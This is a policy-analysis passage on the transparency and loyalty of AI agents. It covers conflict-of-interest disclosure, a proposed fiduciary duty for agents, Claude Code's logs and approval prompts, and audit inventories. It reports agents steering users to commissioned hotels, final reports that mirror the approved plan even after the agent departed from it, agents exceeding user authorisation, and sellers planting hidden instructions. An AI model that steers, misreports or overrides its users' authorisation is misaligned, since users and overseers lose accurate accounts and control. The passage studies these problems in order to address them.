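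Disclosure made the advice more biased. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than those who didn't know. Advisers earned more when the conflict was disclosed.

Some advisers may have exaggerated because they felt it was fair once they had warned the other person, and some may have done so to cancel out the discount they expected. Guessers who know that an adviser gains from high guesses still don't know whether to subtract $2 or $8, and it is hard to ignore a number after hearing it.

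It's unclear how far this carries over to AI agents. In the experiment, the adviser decided how much to bias each suggestion. In the travel example, the managers who set the hotel ranking make that decision. Once the company has published "we may favour partners", they might feel free to favour partners more strongly. But they have a reputation to protect, which the advisers in the laboratory largely didn't.

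In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) reported that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would have implied that the adviser was dishonest or denied the adviser a payment they now knew about. They felt less pressure when someone else disclosed the conflict, when they could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later.

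This effect is probably weaker for AI agents, because a traveller alone with a phone already decides in private and turning down software is less awkward than turning down a person. A chatbot with a warm persona might bring some of it back. Free cancellation for a day would help in either case.

Disclosure worked better when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept one, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. The booking company could respond the same way by ending its commissions, but it would give up far more money than the advisers did.

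A notice can also draw attention to the wrong figure, as the one on mortgage brokers' earnings did. A standard from the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports for AI products that give financial advice avoids this mistake. It calls for information specific to each recommendation when the product makes it, including the main basis for the recommendation, its limitations and at least one alternative. Generic disclaimers don't count. Under a similar rule for travel, the agent would have to name another hotel, but the company could pick a more expensive one unless the rule specified the cheapest.

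### A duty of loyalty

A different kind of rule would make the company resolve the conflict instead of leaving users to correct for it. A *duty of loyalty* legally requires someone to act in the interest of the person they serve and not in their own. Lawyers owe this duty to their clients, and people who owe such duties are called *fiduciaries*.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that this duty should apply to AI agents. They think disclosing conflicts has value but "fails to resolve the underlying problem". The user may never see the options an agent rejected, and may have let it act without asking for approval. One of their examples is an AI travel agent that books an affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper ones with better reviews.

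The duty they propose has four parts. Companies would:

1. disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions
2. not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the user's interests
3. use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else
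4. get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

Disclosure is still one of the four parts, but users no longer depend on it alone. The other three protect even those who skip the notice.

The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy the agent, because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Courts are unlikely to create such a duty on their own, so Congress would have to legislate. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties to their clients or patients. The duty would not cover hotel bookings at first.

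### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a broader version. He argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". He introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The first half of the bill would give people a right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, those with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. A platform would have to let an authorised agent do what its user could do there, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The platform could charge a reasonable fee for excessive traffic. It could also refuse an agent that breached its security standards, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC. These access rights address the fourth of the five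 steps, being able to act, because a shopper who distrusts a platform's own assistant could use a different one.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Warner released in June, would bar an agent from managing a user's affairs in a way that benefits itself to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not sell the user's data or use it for advertising, and it would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request.

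The draft also contains a rule about architecture. An agent couldn't pass its authority to another company's AI system unless the user had expressly authorised it, and that system would owe the same duties. The traveller would therefore have to approve the use of a flight subagent run by another company, but the rule wouldn't cover one run by the booking company itself.

Users can't waive any of these duties by accepting terms of service or consenting in any other way. This is the sharpest difference from a disclosure rule. A booking company complies with the House bill if it clearly labels the €410 hotel as a paid promotion, even if the label helps nobody. Under Warner's draft, the label is no defence if the agent put the company's commission ahead of the traveller's interests.

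The draft doesn't ban commissions outright. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* suggests that agents could carry adverts that don't rely on tracking people, and potentially affiliate links, as long as they don't put their own interests above the consumer's. An agent could recommend a partner hotel, for example, if that hotel was the best match.

The duties might not apply to the booking company, because they cover agents that users authorise to deal with a large online platform. An agent that searches only its owner's hotel database, on a site with 5 million customers, seems to fall outside that definition.

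### The FTC registry

An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could remove a provider that violated its duties, and platforms could then refuse that provider's agents. Losing access to large shopping sites could hurt a company whose product depends on them more than a fine would.

Getting onto the register might be easy. The draft lets the FTC accept a company's own declaration that it complies, and gives the agency or an approved certifier 180 days to evaluate it. An agent could apparently serve customers for six months based only on that declaration, and by then the company might have replaced the model and rewritten the prompt.

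An agent certified by an approved body would be presumed to comply unless someone showed otherwise. The draft bars a certifier from getting most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform. But a certifier could still have a conflict of interest if all its revenue came from ten agent companies that each paid 10%, since each would prefer a lenient inspector.

The draft directs NIST, the US standards institute, to identify or develop standards for checking who an agent is and what its user has authorised, but it doesn't require providers to follow them. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose making compliance a condition of registration.

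### How anyone would measure loyalty

A duty of loyalty spares users from reading disclosures, but someone still has to check whether the agent was loyal. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can do this yet. A buyer may care about price, quality, status and ethics, and the agent often has to guess how much weight to give each. If it guesses wrong, the mistake can look exactly like a decision to favour the company.

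In a single booking, I don't think anyone could reliably tell them apart. The €410 hotel might have been an innocent misjudgement about how much the traveller valued breakfast. Over many bookings it gets easier, because honest mistakes shouldn't systematically benefit the company. Suppose testers find 200 bookings in which the agent chose a clearly worse room than the best one available, and that partner hotels made up 30% of the worse rooms it could have chosen. These figures are invented. If the mistakes had nothing to do with commissions:

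expected number at partner hotels = 200 × 0.30 = 60

Chance alone would rarely push this number above 75. If 130 of the 200 rooms were at partner hotels, something was favouring partners.

The cause might be that partner hotels write better descriptions, which influence the model more, rather than the commission. But the draft's duty doesn't mention intent, and it holds a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations, so this sort of evidence would be well suited to enforcing it. The testers would need to know which hotels were partners. They would learn this from the House bill's internal register, so the two bills would work better together.

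Explaining a particular decision is harder. The draft requires records of what the agent did, but proving disloyalty may require knowing why it did it. Goodman points out that a model's written reasoning isn't yet a reliable account of why it acted, and that when several agents interact, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to the one responsible. She doesn't think these problems rule out a legal duty, because such a duty can push companies and researchers to develop better auditing methods.

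Enforcement also has to make up for how rarely anyone gets caught. For a company that cares only about profit:

fine needed to deter steering = profit from steering ÷ chance of being fined

If steering earns the booking company €10 on each of 100,000 bookings, the company gains €1 million. If it has a 5% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed €20 million, or €200 per affected traveller, for steering to lose money on average. Warner's draft makes fines of that size possible by counting each affected user as a separate violation.

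Private lawsuits alone couldn't police disloyal steering. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that users can't see it and usually lose little from it, so few would sue. They want companies to report certain incidents to the FTC, including those where an agent causes financial damage or seriously departs from the user's instructions. But a company may be slow to report a bias it profits from.

Goodman thinks parts of the bill, especially the registry, may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. An administration that disliked an AI company could threaten its registration, regardless of how the company's agents treated their users.

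### Threats that loyalty doesn't remove

Sellers can manipulate an agent even when the company running it is loyal to its users. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to target agents instead of people, using anything from flattering product descriptions to hidden instructions to make an unauthorised purchase. The duty of care might oblige a provider to guard against hidden instructions, but it is much less clear when a flattering description becomes improper interference.

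The firm notes that the bill also doesn't divide the losses from an agent's expensive mistakes among the consumer, the seller, the platform and the agent's provider. For example, a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a far costlier room than expected.

Loyalty might cost users money too. The firm expects more providers to charge subscriptions or flat fees if they can't earn money from profiling or steering customers. A traveller who books one trip a year might rationally prefer a free agent that costs them €30 on that trip to a loyal one at €5 a month. The non-waiver clause wouldn't let them choose the free agent, even if they fully understood the terms.

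## Tools and subagents shown while the agent works

Programmers already have most of the displays that advocates of mandated transparency want for users of AI agents. Coding agents, which write and edit software, typically show each step as they take it, and some let the user inspect every subagent's work. The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its users understand software far better than most consumers do, so a display that doesn't inform them is unlikely to inform someone using an agent to book a hotel.

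### What an agent can show

Each use of a tool is a *tool call*, which the scaffolding around the model can record automatically. If the booking company copied everything that coding agents offer, the traveller in the example could see:

| Display | When | What the traveller would see |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | Before the task | Hotel search, flight search, payment, email |
| Plan | Before the task | "Find a flight, then a hotel, then book both for under €900" |
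| Live log | During the task | "Searched Lisbon hotels: 2 rooms fit" |
| Subagent transcript | During or after the task | Everything the hotel subagent read and wrote |
| Approval prompt | Before an action | "Pay €410 to this hotel?" |
| Final report | After the task | "Your flight and hotel are booked" |

Only the subagent transcript would show the €380 room that the main agent left out, and only if the company's database had returned it.

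Software records the tool calls shown to users, but the model writes the plan and the final report, so their reliability depends on how accurately the model describes its own work.

### Why a list of subagents goes out of date

A published list of subagents stays accurate only if the company fixes them in advance, which Anthropic doesn't. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code has several built-in types, such as Explore, which can search files but not change them, and users can add their own. The main agent decides during the task whether to start a subagent and writes its instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a feature in which Claude writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in one session. Nobody could list these beforehand, because neither the user nor Anthropic knows how many will run or what instructions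 they will get.

Even a list of types would need constant correction. When the main agent runs on one of Anthropic's Fable models, Explore runs on an Opus model for subscribers but stays on Fable for customers who connect through Amazon's cloud service. The statement "Explore runs on Opus" would therefore be wrong for some users.

A limit stays accurate for longer, because a statement like "No subagent can make a payment" remains true however many subagents the travel agent starts, provided that the software enforces it. Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, and when one working in the background needs approval, the prompt shows that subagent's name. But if the user responds by allowing something for the rest of the session, the permission also covers the main agent, so someone who thinks they have given it to one subagent may have given it to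 all of them.

Users can open a subagent's transcript from a menu, but few probably will, because subagents are meant to keep their searches and files out of the main conversation and return only a summary. Anthropic's *agent view*, a screen for following many sessions at once, shows one line per session, written by a small model, and doesn't list subagents separately. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes a progress screen for the largest jobs that shows the current phase and how many agents have finished. The user approves the whole workflow before it starts and gets one report at the end.

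### How long a log takes to read

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions and the user needs five seconds to read each entry:

300 × 5 seconds = 1,500 seconds = 25 minutes

That is a long session by recent standards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counted 355,942 tool calls in 5,475 sessions that developers had recorded while working on their own software, an average of 65 per session. A log of 65 calls would take about five and a half minutes to read. If each of 100 subagents made 65 calls, the log would have 6,500 entries and take about nine hours to read.

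Only 0.3% of these actions, or about one in a log of 300, matched the researchers' pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A user would spend 25 minutes reading the whole log to find that action, but only five seconds reading a display that showed nothing else. However, it is hard to decide which actions are consequential. A pattern that matches deletions would miss an agent that uploads a private file or picks the more expensive hotel.

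### The "Read 3 files" dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic shortened Claude Code's log, which angered some users. According to *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026), earlier versions listed every file the agent opened and the number of lines it read. Version 2.1.20 replaced this with summaries such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a keyboard shortcut to see the names. A developer writing as Yoshi objected in a blog post, "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down".

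Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, answered in February on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. He wrote that when the product launched, the agent could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. He said it now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and the growing list of tool calls overwhelmed people. Anthropic's staff had tried the shorter display for over a month before its release. Cherny said most users preferred it, but he gave no figures.

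The developers who objected had specific uses for the file names. One, the chief technology officer of a company with a large and varied codebase, said that a word like "payment" can appear in several unrelated parts of the code, so the agent easily starts in the wrong place. This developer wanted to see the names in the first three seconds and then move on to other work. Others said the names let them interrupt early and supply missing context. Several couldn't think of a use for a bare count of files.

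A developer who uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, had a more serious complaint. Sighted users can skip over a long log, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. The new design offered this developer only "no information" or "all information", whereas the file names shown in the old design had been about the right amount.

Cherny's first remedy was to change an existing setting, verbose mode, to show file names without the model's reasoning. Anthropic kept the setting's name, so many people assumed it would still fill their screens with text. On 17 February, according to Anthropic's changelog (2026), Claude Code began showing the current file or search under the summary line while the agent worked. This was close to what the technology officer had asked for. Meanwhile, another developer had released claude-devtools, a free program that rebuilds the detailed display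 from logs that Claude Code stores on the user's computer.

People who complain on a forum aren't a fair sample of users, so Cherny may be right about the majority. But for those who complained, the file names were useful at all five steps from noticing to acting. They saw the names at once, knew which files should be there, and could stop the agent with a keystroke. A traveller couldn't use "Searched 3 sites" this way, and the sites' names wouldn't help much more. Travellers know about prices, dates and locations, so a useful live display would have to show those.

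The outside program also depended on where the logs were stored. A booking company would probably keep its agent's logs on its own servers, so a customer couldn't build a better display without a legal right to the records, such as the one in Senator Warner's draft bill.

### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

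Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts, so it had a reason to choose numbers that made prompts look useless. Careful users can also have a high approval rate. If 97% of commands are safe, a user who reads every prompt closely should approve 97% of them, and Anthropic accepts that most of the commands were probably routine. Better evidence comes from its test with 1,053 paid testers, who stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

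Anthropic reports that 62% of users had also at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that at launch she read every prompt extremely carefully and often refused. The agent needed closer watching then. As it improved, careful reading would have changed users' answers less often, so it is understandable that people stopped reading closely.

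Users may treat plans so differently because a plan typically comes before the work begins, when changes are easy to make, and covers the whole task in terms they can compare with their request. The 39% still overstates how well people review plans. Rejecting a plan may only be a way of asking for a different approach, and people who ask for a plan presumably intend to read it. Measuring how many flaws they catch would require a test with deliberately flawed plans.

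Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. The display that users were most likely to notice is therefore disappearing from the default settings. Users may well be safer, as they were with Chrome's redesigned warning, but they will know less about what the agent does. In March, Anthropic reported that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what a user authorised. It called the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

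A law requiring a prompt before every action would force companies to bring back the design that users click through. The proposed Digital Fairness Act is more promising in this respect because it concerns contracts, and an agent might run hundreds of searches to book a trip but conclude only two or three contracts.

### Plans and reports compared with the log

An approved plan helps only if the agent follows it, or reports honestly when it doesn't. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by comparing three records of each coding session: what the agent said it would do, the log of what it did, and its final message to the user. They reduced each record to a sequence of six kinds of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They could then calculate how far the agent had departed from its plan:

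divergence = 1 − (longest run of planned steps found in the log in the same order, allowing gaps) ÷ (number of planned steps)

If an agent plans four steps and the log contains three of them in the planned order, the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25.

The final messages mentioned about one action in eleven, so a message sent after 300 actions would mention about 27. Leaving out the rest isn't bad in itself, since few users want to read about every file the agent opened. But the share was the same in sessions where a human later had to correct the work, so a sparse report doesn't indicate that something went wrong.

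More worryingly, the further the agent departed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of the log. A user who had approved the plan would then read a report that seemed to confirm the agent had followed it.

Most of these sessions came from Claude Code, and a language model extracted the plans and claims from the text. The researchers also tried to measure how often agents made false claims, but their automated judge accepted many more claims than a human reader did, so they drew no conclusion.

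Subagents add another layer of summary. If a subagent's summary mentioned one in eleven of its actions, and the main agent's final message mentioned one in eleven of those, the user would learn of about one in 121 of the subagent's actions.

### Whether better displays help people catch errors

If model-written reports leave out so much, a better view of the log might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies with twelve people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, each action and screenshots.

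The participants in the first study worked at a large technology firm and already knew about agents. They gave the agent everyday tasks and could step in at any time. Even so, person and agent together got the wrong answer in five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They failed in only one of nine attempts to order a pizza. In that attempt, the log listed three items in the cart and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

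For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays. People liked the flowchart of the agent's process least and found the fewest errors with it. The most successful display showed what the task required. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so seeing the process clearly may have reassured them about a result they should have checked.

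The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy was about the same. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old display, so their trust was more poorly calibrated in those cases. With twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it doesn't support the idea that more transparency would fix the problem.

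Other research is mostly consistent with this. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people watched web agents attentively, yet many lost track of whether the agent was running, had stopped or was waiting for them. One participant, who had left the action previews off, didn't realise the agent had added four croissants to the cart. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues, which found that involving users in planning didn't lead to appropriate trust. That is a reason not to read too much into the fact that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans.

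Experts can do better with a good display. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a branching diagram with errors in red. One expert user saw three errors in a branch that had failed to produce a web page. He worked out that the first was harmless, because later searches had succeeded, and traced the failure to the other two. The fix was to let the agent write files directly. This is one case, chosen by the researchers, and the diagnosis depended on the user knowing what an oversized argument list was.

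### What builders want to see

In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who both built and used systems with several agents. Eight had technical jobs and five had roles such as product manager or designer.

For their own work, many of them wanted a lot of detail about what information each agent had when it made a decision, why it chose a tool, and what messages the agents sent one another. One wanted to scroll through these messages like a group chat. Another complained that such systems produce so much text that it's hard to keep track, and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part.

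Participants generally thought ordinary users needed something else. One wanted companies to explain a product's limits, and another noticed that companies list everything a product can do but very rarely what it can't. Android's permission lists had the same gap. Others recommended short summaries of the system's purpose, strengths and weaknesses. One participant argued that it was too early for much user-facing transparency and that transparency for developers should come first.

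The "catch-22" in the title concerns timing. One interviewee thought transparency was essential for long-term trust, but that customers first wanted proof that the system worked. Another said people usually don't care about transparency until something goes wrong. A company might therefore put off keeping detailed logs until customers ask for them, and would then have no record of the first failure.

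Thirteen people from one company can't represent the industry, and they were guessing about what other users need. Still, they had little commercial reason to understate the value of logs, which they wanted for themselves.

### From programmers to travellers

In some ways, consumers should find it easier than developers do to supervise an agent. "Hotel, €410, no refund" is easier to understand than a shell command. A traveller might get one approval prompt for a trip, while Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. People might keep reading the prompts while they are this rare, but they will see more of them once every shop and bank has an agent that sends approval prompts.

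But programmers have advantages that travellers lack. They can often test the agent's work, compare it with the previous version and undo it. They may also work on the same project every day, so they know which files the agent ought to open. The traveller doesn't know Lisbon's hotels that well, which is partly why they delegated the search. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study missed many errors even though their consumer tasks were simple and they had more technical experience than most people, so typical consumers would probably do no better.

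Anthropic also has little reason to hide a particular file name, whereas the booking company gains by hiding the €380 room. The company could fill the live log with accurate entries such as "Compared prices" and "Checked reviews", which would make the agent look diligent without revealing what it had rejected.

### Displays worth the user's time

Reading has to save the user enough to justify the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that on one trip in 20 the full log would reveal a way to save €30, and that reading it takes 25 minutes:

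value of reading = €30 × 1/20 ÷ 25 minutes = 6 cents a minute, or €3.60 an hour

Suppose instead that the company shows only a short plan, one approval prompt and a receipt. If reading all three takes a minute and reveals half as many savings, reading them is worth 75 cents a minute, or €45 an hour. Most people would reasonably skip the log but might read these shorter items.

A plan is worth reading only if it states the assumptions that affect the result. For example, "Search hotels, compare them, book the best" doesn't define "best", while "I'll put partner hotels first unless you ask for the cheapest" states a preference the traveller can change before the search begins. The software should also alert the user when the agent departs from a plan they have approved, since the agent's final report may not mention it.

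Companies should keep prompts for payments, cancellations, messages sent in the user's name and the sharing of sensitive data. A payment prompt could also include a price comparison like the one on the payday loan envelopes. "Pay €410? The cheapest room that fits your request is €380" would take about five seconds to read, the same as one log entry.

A receipt is a short record of what the agent paid, agreed to and shared. Software should compile it from confirmed results, not from the model's account of its work. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of web agents, found that participants wanted this kind of confirmation, and suggests checking an agent's claims against the state of the web page. Such a check would have caught the missing item in the pizza order. The traveller's receipt should come from the hotel's booking system and show the cancellation deadline, because finding the €380 room an hour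 later helps only if they can still cancel the room they booked.

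## Technical documentation for experts and regulators

Few travellers would spend 25 minutes reading an agent's log, but an auditor might as part of the job. Many supporters of transparency therefore want companies to describe an agent's architecture to people who can understand it and then warn users, press the company to improve, or enforce the law. A few competent readers could be enough if the documents are accurate and the readers' findings lead to change.

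### What developers publish without a legal duty

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition of the AI Agent Index, gives a good idea of what such readers can find at present. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be prominent, for example because people searched for it at least 10,000 times or because its developer was worth $1 billion or more. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for many kinds of task, and this last requirement would have excluded the travel agent.

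Twelve of the 30 agents were chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 were platforms for automating business tasks. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields about each agent, including its model, tools, memory, approval requirements and safety tests. They used only public information and, where possible, demo accounts. They didn't test how the agents behaved.

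They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, or 17%. The gaps were much more common in the eight fields about safety, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty. If the 227 gaps include those 135, as they seem to, then for everything else:

share of fields empty = (227 − 135) ÷ (1,350 − 240) ≈ 8%

Some kinds of information were also much easier to find than others:

| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
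|---|---|
| Compliance with a recognised standard, such as one for data security | 25 |
| A general framework for AI safety | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent and not only its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The fourth and fifth rows differ because a model that is safe in conversation may cause harm once it has a payment tool and a memory. The amount of information also varied a lot between developers. Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one.

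A company with an empty field may have done testing but kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. But Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, and only 23% responded, with four of the 30 sending substantive comments. A company with good unpublished results could easily have mentioned them then, although large companies probably ignore many emails from academics.

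The Index describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, so some entries are out of date. At that time, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default. EU law now generally requires agents to identify themselves as AI.

The voluntary disclosures in the table suggest that companies publish what their customers ask for. Businesses that buy software often insist on security certificates, so most developers have them. But hardly any buyers require a safety report about the agent itself.

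### An inventory of what an agent can do

Reviewers also need the information in a consistent form. Many software suppliers already provide a *software bill of materials*, a list of a program's components that buyers can check for known flaws. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar document for an agent's powers. A list of components might show that an agent includes a web browser, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval.

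Their inventory has ten groups of fields. For the travel agent, some of the entries might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | What a reviewer could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Payment, with no automatic refund | Which mistakes would be hard to undo |
| Credentials | All subagents share one payment key | Whether the hotel subagent could pay |
| Approval | Before every payment by the main agent | What can happen without the user |
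| Memory | Passport number, kept for two years | What a data breach would expose |
| Delegation | Another company runs the flight subagent | Who else handles the traveller's data |
| Logs | Main agent's tool calls only | Whether anyone could trace a subagent's mistake |

The system prompt would reveal little of this. It might forbid the hotel subagent from making payments, but models don't always follow their prompts. The inventory shows that the subagent has the payment key and could pay anyway, without the approval that the main agent needs. Retention periods and logging are settings in ordinary software, so they may not appear in any prompt.

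The inventory can include a *hash* of the prompt, a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes if anyone edits it, but not the text itself. A reviewer would learn that the booking company had changed its prompt in March, but not what the change was. Leaving out the text protects trade secrets and also conceals the line about partner hotels. None of the ten groups covers commissions or ranking, because Dutta and Moharir designed the inventory for security reviews. Someone could examine every entry and still not know why the agent chose the €410 room.

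Dutta and Moharir completed the inventory for 13 open-source agents, and seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Most kept poor records. Coding agents averaged 34.6 on a 100-point scale of how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, and agents that answer questions from a collection of documents averaged 21.0.

In another test, the researchers made 33 changes to the inventories, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software correctly identified them all. This was a fairly easy test, because the software only had to compare two versions of a form. If the booking company gave its agent a new tool and didn't declare it, the software would miss the change. Dutta and Moharir accept that the inventory depends on accurate declarations.

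Inventories of commercial agents are harder to check. Anyone can check an open-source agent's inventory against its code, but 23 of the 30 agents in the Index were fully closed, so an outside reviewer would have to trust the company or get access to its systems.

### Who would receive the documents

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring such an inventory, though not for the public. The Act regulates AI systems and never defines "agent", but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent is a system. The Act treats a system separately from the model inside it, so if the booking company builds its agent on another firm's model, each firm has its own duties.

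The Act's heaviest documentation duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not on how many tools or subagents it has. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, but the travel agent almost certainly isn't. Under Articles 11 and 13, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and give the organisation using the system (the "deployer", here the employer) instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limitations and human oversight. Job applicants don't receive the documentation, although the employer must tell them it is using the system. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

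Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should begin by listing everything its agent can do to the outside world, where data goes, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. That list would overlap heavily with Dutta and Moharir's inventory. Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways that the provider can't trace.

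In the United States, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) would cover foundation models. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced it on 26 March, and it was still in committee in August, according to PolicySoup. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write the detailed rules and receive some of the information privately. The public would get a consumer-friendly version of the disclosures on each company's website and a machine-readable version on the FTC's website.

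The bill would require companies to describe their training data, the model's intended purposes and known limitations, the computing power used, and its performance on subjects such as health, elections and hiring. It doesn't mention tools, subagents, memory or permissions. It could still apply to the booking company, because its threshold of 10 million monthly users seems to include everyone who uses the underlying model. But a company that builds on another developer's model would mostly have to link to that developer's disclosures and report its own significant changes to the model. The traveller could follow the link and learn about the training data, but not about the partner hotels.

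The newest proposal is a Senate bill that Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced on 24 September. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the bill would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The senators introduced it as the AI Systems Transparency Act, according to Targeted News Service. "Systems" is broader than "models" and could include agents, depending on the bill's definitions.

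In a December 2025 letter published by Senator Britt's office, the four sponsoring senators called model and system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". They wrote that this information lets third-party evaluators assess a model's risks and helps organisations, governments and consumers make better decisions. Evaluators are a plausible audience, but consumers who skip a one-page permission list are unlikely to read a system card, which can run to hundreds of pages.

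### How financial reporting found its readers

The best precedent for relying on expert readers is corporate financial reporting. Mary Graham, who co-wrote *Full Disclosure*, recounts its history in *Disclosure Dilemmas*. After investors' huge losses in the Depression, Congress passed laws in 1933 and 1934 that required publicly traded companies to disclose their financial risks. At first the laws didn't standardise the reports, and they left out railways and banks. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt, called the requirement "a modest first installment".

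Over time, investors pressed for more disclosure, and companies found the data useful too. Accountants, auditors and rating agencies came to depend on the reports for their living, so they had a reason to defend them. After each new crisis, Congress made the rules broader and stricter. Accountants later took the lead in proposing international standards, which 168 countries have adopted. Graham concludes that disclosure can take "years or decades" to make products and services safer.

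Intermediaries could still fail decades after disclosure became mandatory. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts, and Congress set up a board to oversee auditors only the following year, 69 years after the first federal disclosure law. Some intermediaries also predated the disclosure rules, such as Moody's, which began rating railway bonds in 1909. This gives some support to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that intermediaries don't need a mandate, though Moody's had much less information before companies had to publish accounts.

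Financial reporting has an advantage over documentation about agents, because a few readers with enough money can affect the terms that everyone else gets, which software shoppers couldn't do. A fund manager who reads a company's accounts and decides its shares are too cheap can buy millions of them, which pushes the price up. Investors who never read the accounts then pay a price that partly reflects them. An expert who discovers that an agent favors partner hotels can only take one customer's bookings elsewhere.

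Financial accounts also cover a fixed period, so an auditor can spend months on them. But the booking company might change its agent's prompt or tools several times before anyone finishes reviewing the first version.

### Who pays for the reading

Fund managers read accounts because they can make money from what they learn. For most agents, nobody has a comparable reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thorough review of the travel agent costs €20,000 and would save 10,000 travellers €30 each:

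benefit = 10,000 × €30 = €300,000

The review is worth 15 times what it costs, but most travellers wouldn't know they needed it. No traveller would pay more than €30 for it, and each would do best to let the others pay.

Research grants fill some of this gap. MATS, a research programme, paid stipends to two of the Index's authors. But the Index covers 30 agents, while a directory that Staufer and colleagues mention lists more than 600 agent products. Governments could pay for more reviews, as they do for restaurant inspections, but they would need staff who understand agents.

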